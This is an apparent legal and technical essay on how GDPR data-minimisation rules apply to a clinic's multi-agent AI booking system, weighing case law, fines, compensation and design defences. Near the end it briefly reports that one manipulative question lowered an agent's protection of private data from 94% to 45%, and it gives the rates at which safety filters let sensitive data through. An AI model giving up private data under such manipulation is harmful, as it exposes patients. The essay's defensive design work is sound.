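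An ordinary function often receives only a reference to a record, and if it reads just the phone number, it does nothing with the diagnosis. A language model performs calculations on all the text in its prompt, so it processes any diagnosis included there, even if its answer never mentions it. It is therefore reasonable to expect the clinic to justify what enters each model's prompt, but not each line of code.

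### Data the clinic already holds lawfully

The clinic's best defence is that Article 5(1)(c) ties necessity to purposes. The clinic obtained the diagnosis lawfully, still needs it to treat the patient, and has used it only within the service she asked for. The clinic could argue that moving the diagnosis from one part of the software to another does not change what it knows about her. The AEPD applies minimisation to each operation as well, but its guidance does not bind a court.

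*Pankki S* weakens this defence. The CJEU explained that J.M. was entitled to the date of each consultation partly because processing must meet the conditions of Articles 5 and 6 "at the point of the processing itself". If lawful collection justified every later use, the dates would have been little help in checking lawfulness. But the Court was interpreting the right of access and did not have to decide how minimisation applies to the steps of a task.

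The EDPB comes closer to that question in its guidance on defaults. It says that controllers should design organisational measures to process, from the outset, only the minimum data "necessary for the specific operations", particularly when giving staff different levels of access. *Digi* also supports the patient's case, because the company had to delete a test copy of data that it still lawfully held elsewhere.

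Even if a court judged necessity only against the overall purpose, and not for each operation, the clinic would only partly succeed. Of the coordinator's 28 unneeded field deliveries, 15 contain one of the five fields that no worker needs, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and these would still be unnecessary. The number falls to 12 if the coordinator uses the diagnosis to choose a doctor, because the diagnosis is then necessary for the booking as a whole.

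### Needs that nobody could foresee

An authority reading the clinic's log a year later can easily call a field unnecessary. For example, it can see that the insurer never asked for the patient's address, but when the coordinator wrote its message, nobody knew whether the insurer would ask.

Judging the clinic with hindsight would be unfair, and the rule that processing must be lawful when it happens also protects the controller. If insurers ask for the address in nine out of ten bookings, sending it in advance is not clearly unnecessary just because the tenth insurer did not ask.

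However, uncertainty about one field does not justify sending the whole record. The experts who set the allowed sets for El Yagoubi and colleagues largely agreed, so people who know the work can usually say in advance what a well-defined task needs. A vague request would leave more room for disagreement, and a controller deserves more latitude there.

The EDPB expects controllers to decide in advance which features and parameters of their systems are permissible. In one of its examples, a hospital gives access to a patient's file only to the medical staff assigned to treat her in their department. It widens access if other departments become involved, and narrows it to a few people after she has been discharged and the bill settled. The hospital does not know on admission which departments will need the file, but it has already decided the conditions for access.

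A clinic can do the same for its agents. If it has never analysed what data they need, it will struggle to rely on uncertainty, because it bears the burden of showing that its processing complies.

### A systematic flaw or an isolated lapse

Article 25 requires measures, so one unnecessary message may be weak evidence of whether a controller has complied. The CJEU considered how much a single error proves in a case about a mistake at a German electronics shop.

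A customer bought an appliance on credit at a Saturn shop. The contract listed his address, employer, income and bank details. At the collection counter, another customer jumped the queue, and staff mistakenly gave him the appliance and the papers. An employee got everything back and returned it to the buyer within half an hour. The buyer sued for compensation.

In *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (2024), the CJEU held that such a mistake is not enough by itself to show that the controller's measures were inappropriate under Articles 24 and 32, following its approach to hackers in C-340/21. But the court added that the mistake can indicate inappropriate measures, since it may result from negligence or a failure in the controller's organisation. The national court therefore has to consider all the controller's evidence.

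This case is closer to the clinic's situation than the Bulgarian hack, because the shop's own staff made the mistake. By the same reasoning, the clinic would have to explain even one diagnosis shared by mistake. It could respond with the code of its filter, its test results and a record of what it did after finding the message. If the coordinator sends the full record every time, the clinic has no comparable evidence. The EDPB says that each measure should "produce the intended results", and an instruction to share little has clearly not done so if the full record still goes out at every booking.

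Many systems will fall between these extremes. If 8% of messages to the reminder writer contain a diagnosis, the clinic's 200 daily bookings produce 16 such messages a day, or 4,000 in 250 working days. These would be hard to describe as isolated lapses.

A systematic flaw can also produce a low overall rate. Suppose 3 of the clinic's 600 daily delegation messages (0.5%) contain an unneeded diagnosis, and all three concern patients who asked to renew a prescription when they booked. If the coordinator forwards the diagnosis whenever someone makes that request, the flaw affects every patient in that group.

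The clinic should therefore ask whether the same kind of request would cause the same over-sharing again, and how often it happens. The clinic's response once it knew, or should have known, about the problem also matters. The AEPD has warned controllers that agents can behave differently from one run to the next, so a clinic that relies on unchecked free-text messages cannot easily claim to be surprised by over-sharing.

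### Whether low risk or high cost is an excuse

The wording of Articles 5(1)(c) and 25 does not require anyone to have suffered harm. In the Saturn case, the CJEU listed infringement, damage and a causal link as three separate conditions for compensation, which implies that an infringement can occur without damage.

In two other disputes, the CJEU has dealt with alleged or established infringements in which the data stayed inside an organisation. In one, the Austrian postal service used an algorithm to attribute political affinities to people. According to Bird & Bird's *ECJ: Mere breach of GDPR does not justify a claim for damages*, the plaintiff had not consented, and the postal service did not pass the information about him to third parties. The Court treated his right to compensation as separate from the breach.

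The other dispute began at a German savings bank, where an employee opened a customer's data several times without authorisation. SCL's *CJEU rules that a supervisory authority is not required to exercise a corrective power* (2024) reports that she confirmed in writing that she had not copied, kept or passed on the data. The question for the CJEU was what a supervisory authority must do about such a breach. Neither dispute concerned unnecessary sharing between software components, so they support the premise about outsiders but not the rest of the argument.

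The clinic could still rely on Article 25(1), which requires controllers to take account of risk. Suppose its agents run on its own server, their memory is cleared after each booking and no employee can read the messages. Patients would then face almost no risk, and the clinic could argue that it has to do very little more to protect them. This argument would give legal support to the view that over-sharing is acceptable among trusted agents.

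Low risk can reduce what Article 25 demands, but it does not answer the claim under Article 5. The EDPB quotes a 2014 statement in which its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, said that principles including data minimisation should remain the same "whatever the processing and the risks for the data subjects". The Working Party also called the principles "inherently scalable", because controllers have always taken the nature and scope of the processing into account when applying them. Low risk can therefore justify simpler filters and fewer checks, but it does not justify processing a diagnosis that is not needed.

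The AEPD draws a similar line between certain effects and risks. If a controller records all of someone's communications, the effect on that person's rights is certain. Without a legal ground, the recording is already a regulatory breach, and a later leak would be an additional impact. In the clinic's case, the system certainly processes the diagnosis unnecessarily, but there is only a risk that the diagnosis will leave the system.

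The clinic might also try to excuse the over-sharing by citing the cost of preventing it. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a prototype filter for messages and shared memory on 120 scenarios. The filter cut internal over-sharing from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. They suggest that healthcare and other highly regulated industries would probably accept the drop in task success, while makers of consumer agents might find it commercially prohibitive.

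The EDPB's position on cost makes that distinction harder to defend. A company that makes consumer agents may choose the cheapest filter that works, but it cannot omit filtering just because customers prefer a slightly more capable product.

The lost tasks do matter under Article 5(1)(c), which also requires data to be adequate. Most of the additional failures occurred where agents had a legitimate need to share data. In a separate test of 50 scenarios, a ban on sharing any sensitive data between agents cut task success to between 35% and 65%. If a filter causes a booking to fail, the clinic should find out which field was missing and allow only that field, because the failure does not justify sending the other eleven.

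### Five test cases

The following conclusions assume that the clinic runs its models on its own well-secured servers and that no outsider obtains the data. They are predictions, since no court has ruled on these facts.

| Case | Article 5(1)(c) | Article 25(1) | Article 25(2) | Article 32 | Deciding premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call with a full record | Infringed for five fields | Probably infringed | Probably infringed | Not infringed | Minimisation applies to each operation |
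| Short-lived sub-agent | Probably infringed | Infringed if routine | Infringed if routine | Not infringed | No outsider or harm is required |
| Memory shared across patients | Infringed | Infringed | Infringed | Probably infringed | The component did not need the data |
| Diagnoses sent to the scheduler | Infringed if a rating is enough | Same | Same | Not infringed | Need, or minimisation for each operation |
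| One stray message despite good filters | Probably infringed | Not infringed | Probably not infringed | Not infringed | Regular over-sharing shows ineffective measures |

#### One model call with a full record

Suppose the clinic replaces its agents with one model call. Code puts the patient's 12-field record into the prompt, and the model returns a proposed appointment slot, a completed insurance form and a reminder. Ordinary software then sends each result to the right place. The code still passes the record to a model, even though no agent passes data to another.

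Seven of the fields serve some part of this job, so the clinic may supply them together. Dividing the job so that the model receives the policy number for the form but not for the reminder would be artificial. Supplying the other five fields infringes Article 5(1)(c) because they serve no part of the job. The clinic has probably also infringed both parts of Article 25, because its code inserts those five fields at every booking and a programmer could remove them in minutes. Supplying too much data to its own secure model does not, by itself, infringe Article 32.

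A court would have to decide whether a model call is one operation or several. Treating it as one is more workable, but it could tempt a clinic to merge its agents so that each model is allowed to receive more data. *Mousse* offers some protection against this, because the patient could argue that separate agents were a workable and less intrusive alternative.

#### A short-lived sub-agent

The scheduler starts a sub-agent to turn "a week on Thursday" into a date. The framework gives the sub-agent the entire conversation, including the diagnosis. The sub-agent returns the date two seconds later and shuts down, and the system keeps no record of the exchange.

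The sub-agent needed only the phrase and the day the patient wrote it. Keeping the copy only briefly helps the clinic with storage limitation, but it does not make the diagnosis necessary. The EDPB tells controllers to limit even temporary storage of copies. If the framework routinely passes on unnecessary data like this, the clinic has also infringed Article 25, because although the risk is small, passing on just one phrase would take little effort. These facts do not suggest a security failure under Article 32.

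To find against the clinic, a court would have to rule that processing can be unlawful even if it leaves no trace and affects nobody. The GDPR's text supports that ruling, but judges might avoid the question by treating the sub-agent as part of the scheduler's own operation. If a patient complained, though, the clinic could not easily show that the framework had sent only what was needed, because it would have no record of what the sub-agent received.

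#### Memory shared across patients

Suppose all the agents can read the clinic's shared memory, which keeps the conversation from every completed booking. After 250 working days, it holds 50,000 conversations. For each new booking, the system retrieves the five most similar old conversations and adds them to the scheduler's prompt. The scheduler therefore reads another patient's conversation 1,000 times a day.

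This is the clearest infringement of the five. Other patients' histories are not necessary to book this patient's appointment, whether a court looks at the whole purpose or at each operation. Even if old bookings help the scheduler make better choices, a rule such as "allow forty minutes for a first knee appointment" would preserve the lesson without the patient's identity or history. The design also infringes Article 25(1), because it does nothing to limit the reuse, and Article 25(2), because by default it keeps the data too long and makes them too accessible.

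It is harder to say whether internal over-sharing infringes Article 32. Under confidentiality, the EDPB recommends limiting each employee's access to data about people within that employee's remit, and this memory has no such limit. The AEPD warns that if past cases are stored in a memory without compartments, a customer could use crafted prompts to infer information about others. However, it lists missing compartments and excessive retention among the threats from *authorised* processing, which makes minimisation the more natural basis for a decision.

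A court would have to rule that improving new bookings does not require identifiable old ones. *Digi* makes that more likely, because the company in that case could not keep its test copy after testing.

#### Diagnoses sent to the scheduler

The coordinator sends the scheduler the patient's diagnosis at every booking. El Yagoubi and colleagues explain their allowed sets with nearly the same example, in which scheduling requires time slots but not diagnoses. In the clinic, though, the scheduler also needs information about how soon the patient must be seen.

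If a nurse has already rated the case as urgent or routine, and the rating works as well as the diagnosis, the scheduler does not need the diagnosis. By sending it anyway, the clinic infringes Article 5(1)(c) and, because it does so at every booking, Article 25(1) and (2). If the diagnosis leads to clearly better bookings and no less revealing field would work as well, the clinic has a good defence. In either case, the clinic does not infringe Article 32 if the messages are secure.

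The law is less certain if the coordinator also uses the diagnosis to choose a doctor. The diagnosis is then necessary for the booking as a whole, so the clinic has infringed Article 5(1)(c) only if minimisation applies to each operation separately, which a court would have to decide. The clinic can rely on the word "purposes" in Article 5(1)(c), while the patient can rely on *Pankki S* and the EDPB's guidance. The patient has the better argument, because the coordinator's choice of doctor gives the scheduler no reason to read the diagnosis.

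#### One stray message despite good filters

In the last case, the clinic has listed the fields each worker may receive, and its code drops all the others. A filter also checks free text for health information. A patient's remark about being tired "since the treatment started" gets past the filter and reaches the reminder writer, which does not use it. Staff find the message during a weekly review and correct the filter.

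The message probably infringes Article 5(1)(c), which makes no exception for accidents. Article 5(1)(f) requires "appropriate security", but Article 5(1)(c) contains no similar qualification. This counts against any argument by the clinic that minimisation, like security, only requires it to manage risks. A small lapse can still be an infringement, since recital 148 expressly recognises minor infringements.

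The clinic has probably not infringed Article 25 or Article 32, provided it can show how its filter works and how it tests it. For Article 25, a court would have to extend the reasoning in the Saturn case, which concerned Articles 24 and 32. That would be a small extension, because in *Russmedia* the CJEU assessed measures under Articles 24 and 25 in the same concrete way. The patient could point out that Article 25(2) requires the controller to "ensure" that it processes only necessary data. But the controller must do so through "appropriate" measures, which suggests that one failure is not decisive.

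The result might change if such messages kept appearing. The prototype filter that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested still let through unneeded data in 2.4% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 6.8%). At 200 bookings a day, that rate would affect about five bookings a day, with an interval of about one to fourteen. The clinic would have to find out whether those bookings had a common cause before it could describe them as isolated lapses.

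## What follows from an infringement

The clinic likely infringed the GDPR in most of those test cases, but that alone does not mean it had a data breach or owes anyone compensation. An *infringement* is any failure to comply with the GDPR. A *personal data breach* is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. *Damage* is harm to a person, financial or otherwise, and Article 82 gives a right to compensation only if an infringement caused it.

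| Event at the clinic | Infringement | Personal data breach | Compensable damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator sends the reminder writer a diagnosis that nobody reads | Probably | No | Probably not |
| A curious receptionist reads diagnoses in the log | Probably | Yes | Possible |
| A reminder containing one patient's diagnosis goes to another patient | Probably | Yes | Possible, and easier to prove |
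| An attacker steals the log despite appropriate security | Not necessarily | Yes | Only if an infringement caused it |

### When over-sharing becomes a notifiable breach

The coordinator's messages go where the clinic's software is designed to send them, and no security measure fails. So an authority would struggle to treat sending them as a personal data breach, even if they contain unnecessary personal data.

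Unauthorised access by an insider can also be a personal data breach. The German savings bank reported its employee's unauthorised look-ups as a breach to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner treated them as one, despite finding no evidence that the employee had passed the data on.

A software component that got past a restriction could be in a similar position to that employee. Suppose the component that writes the clinic's reminders is blocked from reading diagnoses in the system's memory, but a bug lets it read them anyway. A security measure has failed, and the clinic should treat the event as a possible breach even though a program read the data.

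Article 33 requires the controller to notify the supervisory authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The controller need not notify if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must still document the breach. If the breach is likely to result in a high risk, Article 34 requires the controller to also tell the people affected. The bug in the clinic's memory would probably need only an internal record if no person saw the diagnoses and the clinic deleted the copies.

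If a clinic's scheduling agent puts one patient's diagnosis into another patient's confirmation, and staff notice at nine on Monday morning, the clinic has until nine on Thursday to notify the supervisory authority. The notification must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records the breach affected, the likely consequences and the clinic's response. The clinic can supply those numbers only if it can reconstruct what its agents sent.

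Over-sharing can also make a later breach more serious. When an attacker steals the reminder writer's messages, the clinic may not have to tell its patients if the messages contain only names and phone numbers, but it almost certainly will if they contain all 12 fields of each record.

### What a supervisory authority can do

An authority can act on an infringement without any breach or damage. The EDPB confirms that the powers in Article 58(2) are available for enforcing Article 25. Several of them suit an agent system:

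- *Warning*: before launch, the authority tells the clinic that its planned design is likely to infringe the GDPR.
- *Reprimand*: it formally records that the clinic's processing infringed the GDPR.
- *Order to comply*: it tells the clinic to filter delegation messages, for example within three months.
- *Limit or ban*: it stops the agents from using the shared memory, temporarily or for good.
- *Order to erase*: it requires the clinic to delete the unneeded copies from its log.
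- *Suspension of transfers*: it stops prompts from going to a model host outside the EU.
- *Fine*: it can add a fine to these measures or impose one instead.

For a small clinic, a ban could cost more than a fine, because the receptionists would have to take 200 bookings a day by phone until the developers rebuilt the system.

### The two fine ceilings

Article 83 sets a lower ceiling for infringements of Article 25 than for infringements of Article 5:

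| Infringement | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25 or 32 | €10 million | 2% |
| Article 5, 6 or 9 | €20 million | 4% |
| Disobeying an authority's order | €20 million | 4% |

For a company, the higher of the two figures applies. If the clinic has a turnover of €4 million, 2% is €80,000, so its ceiling under Article 25 is €10 million. The percentages set the ceiling once turnover exceeds €500 million. In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the CJEU explained that turnover means the turnover of the whole economic unit, which can comprise several companies. If the clinic belongs to a hospital group with a turnover of €3 billion, the ceilings are €60 million and €120 million.

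These are upper limits, and every fine must be proportionate. A clinic with a turnover of €4 million will not pay €10 million for some unnecessary delegation messages. The authority considers how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, what harm they suffered and which kinds of data it involved. Health data and thousands of bookings would count against the clinic, while the absence of harm would count in its favour.

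Member states can exempt public bodies from fines. German federal law exempts public authorities, so a public hospital may face orders but no fine for a design that would expose a private clinic to both.

The choice of article therefore affects both the maximum fine and the evidence the authority needs, since Article 5 concerns the messages and Article 25 concerns the measures to prevent them. Fines under Article 25 can still be large despite the lower maximum. Ireland imposed one of €265 million over Facebook scraping.

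One design flaw can infringe both Article 5 and Article 25, as when the coordinator sends unneeded diagnoses at every booking. If a controller infringes several provisions through the same or linked processing operations, the total fine may not exceed the amount for the most serious infringement. Here that is the Article 5 ceiling, so the two ceilings do not add up to €30 million. Berlin's commissioner based her main fine against Deutsche Wohnen on Articles 5 and 25(1) together. She added 15 fines of €3,000 to €17,000 under Article 6 for storing the data of individual tenants without a legal ground.

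Article 25 can also affect a fine for infringing another provision. When an authority sets any GDPR fine, it must consider the controller's degree of responsibility, given the controller's measures under Articles 25 and 32. If an attacker stole the clinic's log, a working filter could reduce the fine for poor security even though it had not stopped the theft.

### Fines require intent or negligence

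The main question for the CJEU in *Deutsche Wohnen* was whether an authority can fine a company that is not at fault. Several governments argued that member states could allow such fines because Article 83 does not expressly require fault. The Court disagreed and held that a fine requires intent or negligence.

The Court held that a controller is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it knew that it was infringing the GDPR. The authority does not have to identify a responsible employee or show that the management knew.

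When an agent sends a patient's diagnosis, often no employee has decided to send it. A clinic could say that its model sent the diagnosis unexpectedly, but staff chose the model, gave it the full record and could have read the messages. If every message contained the whole record, opening one would have revealed the problem, so the clinic was at least negligent. The clinic has a better defence if the model's host changed the model overnight and the clinic's weekly check found the longer messages within days.

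No court has decided whether minimisation applies to each operation, so a clinic that relied on a reasonable reading of Article 5(1)(c) could also argue against a fine on the ground that it was unaware its conduct was infringing. That argument would not help with the five fields that no worker needs. It would not prevent an order to change the system, since the fault requirement applies only to fines.

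### When an authority may leave it there

The savings bank's customer learned of the look-ups by chance and complained to Hesse's commissioner. When the commissioner took no action against the bank, the customer asked a court to order the commissioner to intervene, in particular by fining the bank. The case reached the CJEU as C-768/21, *Land Hessen*.

According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-768/21* (2024), an authority need not use a corrective power if this is unnecessary to remedy the shortcoming and ensure full enforcement of the GDPR. The full text, in the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), is more restrictive. An authority may refrain only "exceptionally", for example where the controller already had appropriate measures in principle and acted as soon as it knew of the breach, so that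 the breach ended and would not recur. The authority must use a corrective power where doing so is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. A complainant has no right to demand a fine, but a court can fully review the authority's decision.

The clinic with good filters and one stray message fits this exception well, because staff found the message and corrected the filter. A clinic whose coordinator still forwards the full record does not fit it, because the infringement continues. For cases in between, recital 148 allows a reprimand instead of a fine if the infringement is minor.

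The clinic could cite the commissioner's view in the same case in its defence. The customer had also complained that the bank's employees had comprehensive access rights. The commissioner replied that a controller may, in principle, grant extensive access if every user knows the conditions for using it, and saw no need for a systematic review of all types of access. This view is much more lenient than the Swedish and Italian decisions on staff access. The CJEU did not rule on it, because the German court had asked only about corrective powers. The view also applies poorly to software, because the bank could discipline an employee who ignored the conditions, but not software.

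### Whether the processing itself becomes unlawful

A patient may care more about getting the extra copies deleted than about fines. Unlawful processing is one ground for erasure under Article 17, so she might argue that the clinic's poor design makes its processing unlawful.

The CJEU rejected a similar argument about two other duties in case C-60/22, *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Boîte électronique judiciaire)* (2023). An asylum seeker had challenged the rejection of his application, and Germany's migration office had sent his electronic file to the court. The office had not produced the joint-controller arrangement required by Article 26 or the record of processing activities required by Article 30. The German court asked whether these failures made the processing unlawful.

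The CJEU held, for three reasons, that failing to keep a record of processing or to make an arrangement between joint controllers does not in itself make the processing unlawful. Lawfulness depends on whether the controller has a legal ground under Article 6, and neither duty is one of those grounds or clarifies them. The GDPR also separates its principles, in Chapter II, from the general obligations of controllers, in Chapter IV, and sets a lower maximum fine for breaching those obligations. A missing record or arrangement also does not in itself show that anyone's rights have suffered.

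The judgment does not mention Article 25, but most of this reasoning carries over, so an Article 25 infringement alone probably does not make the processing unlawful. Article 25 belongs to the same section of Chapter IV and has the same lower maximum fine. The patient could argue that Article 25 protects her more directly than a record-keeping duty, because it exists to implement the principles. But Article 5 already covers any unnecessary message that a bad design causes, and if no such message has been sent, her data have not yet gone anywhere they should not.

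The unnecessary messages may still be unlawful under Article 6, where every legal ground except consent covers only *necessary* processing. If the clinic relies on its contract with the patient and does not need her diagnosis to write a reminder, it may have no legal ground for sending the diagnosis to the reminder writer.

She may not need this argument to get the log cleared, because Article 17 also gives her a right to erasure when the data are no longer needed for their purpose. That right covers old copies in the log, but not the medical record the clinic still needs to treat her.

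### When patients can claim compensation

The CJEU set out the basic rule on damages in *C-300/21* (2023), a case about the Austrian postal service's political profiling. The claimant sought €1,000 for great upset, loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. The Court held that an infringement alone does not entitle someone to compensation. The claimant must also prove that the infringement caused damage. The damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness, however, so a small harm can justify a small award.

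Later rulings were more favourable to claimants. In the Bulgarian tax agency case, the CJEU accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself be damage. In C-200/23 of October 2024, a Bulgarian register had put personal data online. CMS's *Neues vom EuGH zum DSGVO-Schadensersatz* reports that the case involved a temporary loss of control over the data. The Court held that this can be enough, provided the claimant shows that she actually suffered damage, however slight.

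Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, went further in a case about the scraping of about 533 million Facebook users' data. Its *Urteil VI ZR 10/24* (2024) treats even a brief loss of control over personal data as damage, without requiring misuse or any other noticeable consequence. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2024) reports that the court considered about €100 appropriate for loss of control alone. The law firm also sees a tension between the ruling and the CJEU's requirement that claimants prove damage.

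Liability has limits even in Germany. Taylor Wessing's *To the point* (2024) notes that a defendant should be able to avoid liability if it can rule out a loss of control. In *Urteil VI ZR 186/22* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse by an unauthorised third party does not justify compensation.

### Losing control of data that never left

Two German rulings from 2025 come closest to the clinic's situation, because in both the data stayed within a circle of related organisations.

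The first case concerned a federal official whose agency let employees of the state of Lower Saxony manage its personnel files. She objected several times without success. The federal data protection commissioner told the government in April 2019 that the practice was unlawful, and it ended that August. An appeal court rejected her claim, partly because the state's employees had the same duty of confidentiality as federal staff. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed in *Urteil VI ZR 365/22* (2025), holding that she had suffered damage as soon as people who were not entitled to her file received it, and that their duty of confidentiality could only reduce the amount of compensation.

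The second ruling, by Germany's Federal Labour Court, concerned an employer preparing to move its personnel data to the cloud service Workday. The employer gave its parent company more of an employee's data than a works agreement allowed. According to PwC's *Compensation for breach of GDPR in case of works agreement*, the court found that the extra transfer was unnecessary and had caused the employee to lose control of the data. heise online's *Too much data in the cloud* reports that the employee had asked for €3,000 and received €200.

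A patient could argue from these rulings that she lost control of her data even if it stayed secret and the clinic meant well. She gave the clinic her diagnosis for treatment, and it went to parts of the system that did not need it, without her knowledge or a chance to object. The employee's case also resembles hers because the court objected to the additional data, not to the whole transfer.

In both cases, however, another organisation's staff or another company received the data. The reminder writer is neither, and if it runs on the clinic's own servers, the clinic has as much control over the diagnosis after the message as it had before. The patient never controlled how the clinic moved data within its software. If every unnecessary internal operation counted as a loss of control, almost every infringement of data minimisation would automatically cause damage, which would be hard to reconcile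 with *C-300/21*.

The Saturn case supports the same conclusion. The CJEU held that a customer's fear of future misuse is not damage if the stranger who briefly held his papers never learned what they contained. A patient has even less reason to fear misuse of a diagnosis that passed through a model's context but reached no person.

A claim based on loss of control is therefore unlikely to succeed if the data never left the clinic's control. A claim based on distress is harder to exclude. The Austrian postal service had not passed the man's political data to anyone either, and the CJEU did not say that this prevented his feelings from counting as damage. But the postal service had created new, sensitive information about him, while the coordinator only moves information the clinic already has. An agent that infers an illness and labels a patient with it would be closer to the Austrian case.

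The patient has a stronger case if another company hosts the reminder writer's model, because her diagnosis then goes to a separate organisation that did not need it. The clinic could answer that the host is a processor bound by its instructions, unlike the state employees, who had no valid authority to handle the official's file, but the Labour Court's ruling casts some doubt on that answer. If 10,000 patients each proved a loss of control and received €100, the clinic would owe €1 million, a quarter of its annual turnover.

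## Designing and testing agent systems that share only what is needed

The clinic can avoid most of these fines, orders and claims by keeping unneeded data out of its agents' messages. Much depends on where it puts the protection. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several common defences on tasks without attacks, which they had chosen because they tend to provoke disclosure. These are the rates of over-sharing:

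| Defence | In the final output | In messages and memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on the final output | 1% | 31% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

Llama Guard and PromptGuard are safety filters made by Meta. The output filter removed almost all the leaks a user would see but had no effect on the agents' internal messages, because it examines only the finished answer. The privacy instruction could have reduced leaks in those messages, since the agents had it before they wrote them, but it lowered the internal leak rate by only two points.

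The researchers' prototype filter masked every sensitive field outside the task's allowed set before a message or memory entry went through. It cut over-sharing in these internal channels from 31.5% to 2.4% but lowered task success by 4.7 points. Over-sharing in final outputs stayed at about 8%, so an internal filter does not replace an output filter.

The benchmark supplied the prototype with a list of allowed fields for every task, but the clinic has to write its own lists and then make its software follow them.

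### Seven measures

The AEPD ends its guide with a chapter on measures. The seven below draw mainly on that chapter, and each serves a particular part of Article 25:

| Measure | What it limits | Part of Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know list | Data a component can reach | Accessibility, 25(2) |
| Message with fixed fields | Data one component sends another | Extent of processing, 25(2) |
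| Filter between agents | Unneeded data in free text | Effective measures, 25(1) |
| Token | Who the data are about | Pseudonymisation, 25(1) |
| Divided memory | Other cases an agent can read | Accessibility, 25(2) |
| Expiry date | How long copies last | Period of storage, 25(2) |
| Component log without content | Copies that build up in logs | Extent and period of storage, 25(2) |

### Need-to-know lists

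A need-to-know list sets out which data a component can access for a given task. The AEPD recommends cataloguing the data first. The clinic would tag each of the record's 12 fields with what it contains and where it comes from. Emails and doctors' notes have no fields, so software has to search them for personal data before anyone can tag them. The clinic would then write the list for each task and enforce it through permissions. The insurance checker's database account could read only four columns, regardless of the instructions in the checker's prompt.

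*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, distinguishes access based on the requester's role, on attributes of the requester and the data, or on the purpose of the request. Purpose-based access suits the clinic best, because the scheduler may need a phone number to move an appointment at short notice but not to book one. Access based only on the scheduler's role would give it the number every time.

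A list fails if an agent can use another component's access. If the coordinator starts a sub-agent and hands over its own credentials, the sub-agent can read everything the coordinator can. The AEPD therefore advises against passing privileges between agents outside predefined flows, and recommends credentials that expire. A list also controls only what an agent reads, so it cannot stop the insurance checker from copying a policy number it has read into a message.

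### Messages with fixed fields

A message with fixed fields works like a form. The sender can fill in only the fields that the developer has defined, with values of the right kind. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, add conditions of use to each message: its purpose, recipient, permitted fields, expiry time, permitted onward destinations and whether a memory may store it. The system works in four steps:

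1. The application prepares several possible messages, from a full explanation to a bare result.
2. It discards those that break the conditions or give the recipient too little to do its job.
3. It sends the least revealing of the rest.
4. If the recipient tries to forward, log or store the message, a program outside the model checks the conditions again. Anything derived from the message can have narrower conditions but not wider ones.

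In one example, an agent has access to the reason a user is unavailable, but the coordinator needs only a meeting time. The agent's message to the coordinator can contain a chosen slot and whether it is feasible. The message expires after one turn, and the coordinator may not forward it or write it to memory.

Enforcing conditions on how text may be used matters even when the text is already short. Xu and colleagues sent identical text with and without enforcement, then attempted forbidden uses, such as forwarding it or reading it after it had expired. These attempts succeeded 99.9% of the time without enforcement and 0.4% of the time with it.

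Agents also succeeded at their tasks more often with restricted messages (56.7%) than with unrestricted sharing (37.3%) in 600 runs based on the MAGPIE negotiations. Current models might not show the same gain, because the tested models were small, dated from 2024 or earlier, and may be more easily distracted by long messages.

The parts the model still writes itself remain a weak point. On 50 AgentLeak tasks, the researchers' software detected no leaks, but the models completed only 64% of the tasks because of formatting and copying mistakes. When code assembled the messages from the permitted fields, the completion rate rose to 100%. The clinic should therefore let code fill in the form.

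Some tasks require conclusions drawn from sensitive data. On 400 such cases, the restrictions cut exposure of forbidden information from 58.4% to 4.2%, but task success fell from 86.5% to 68.4%. Success recovered to 80.4% when the system also tracked earlier disclosures and could send difficult cases to a trusted component that returned only a result. This component's role is similar to that of the nurse in the clinic who turns a diagnosis into an urgency rating.

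### Filters between agents

Some text has to stay free-form, such as a question to a patient about an unusual request, but a filter can check it before delivery. Navaie describes a gate for tool calls that checks whether the use fits the declared purpose, whether each field is necessary and whether the destination is permitted. The gate then allows the call, allows it with some fields removed, or blocks it. It blocks any call that matches no rule. This gate is placed where data leave the system, so the clinic would need another at every hand-over between agents.

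Ogundoyin and Ikram built RECONS, a filter that detects sensitive values, checks whether the recipient may have them, and masks, replaces or rewrites only those the recipient may not have. On 405 AgentLeak scenarios, they compared it with a filter that blacks out every value it detects. RECONS let through 29.3% of the values it should have stopped, and the other filter let through 28.3%. But RECONS preserved 94.1% of the permitted values, while the other filter preserved only 20.5%.

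The figures for permitted values may be unreliable. They are based on 303 values from ten scenarios, and the same table lists 0% for a system with no filter, which should have preserved every permitted value.

RECONS's detector missed 95.5% of the values that the system wrongly let through. In development tests before tuning, the detector recognised 85% of structured identifiers in messages but only about 40% in tool calls and memory entries. Information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as an internal note, got through in 55.7% of cases. A filter is therefore least reliable with remarks like the patient's "since the treatment started", and the clinic should use it as a second layer behind fixed fields.

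The clinic also has to decide whether to block messages or let them pass unchecked when the filter breaks down. Blocking them stops bookings but avoids exposing patients' data, so it is the safer choice as long as receptionists can take over.

### The filter also reads the data

A problem with language-model filters is that they receive personal data themselves. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), an early design, divides a personal assistant into two models. The first, a minimiser, reads the user's whole profile and the task, and selects the data the task needs. The second receives only that selection and talks to outsiders.

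The user sets the task before any outsider joins the conversation, so an outsider cannot get the minimiser to release more. In one test, an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94% of private data, but a single manipulative question reduced that share to 45%. With the minimiser, the share was 97%.

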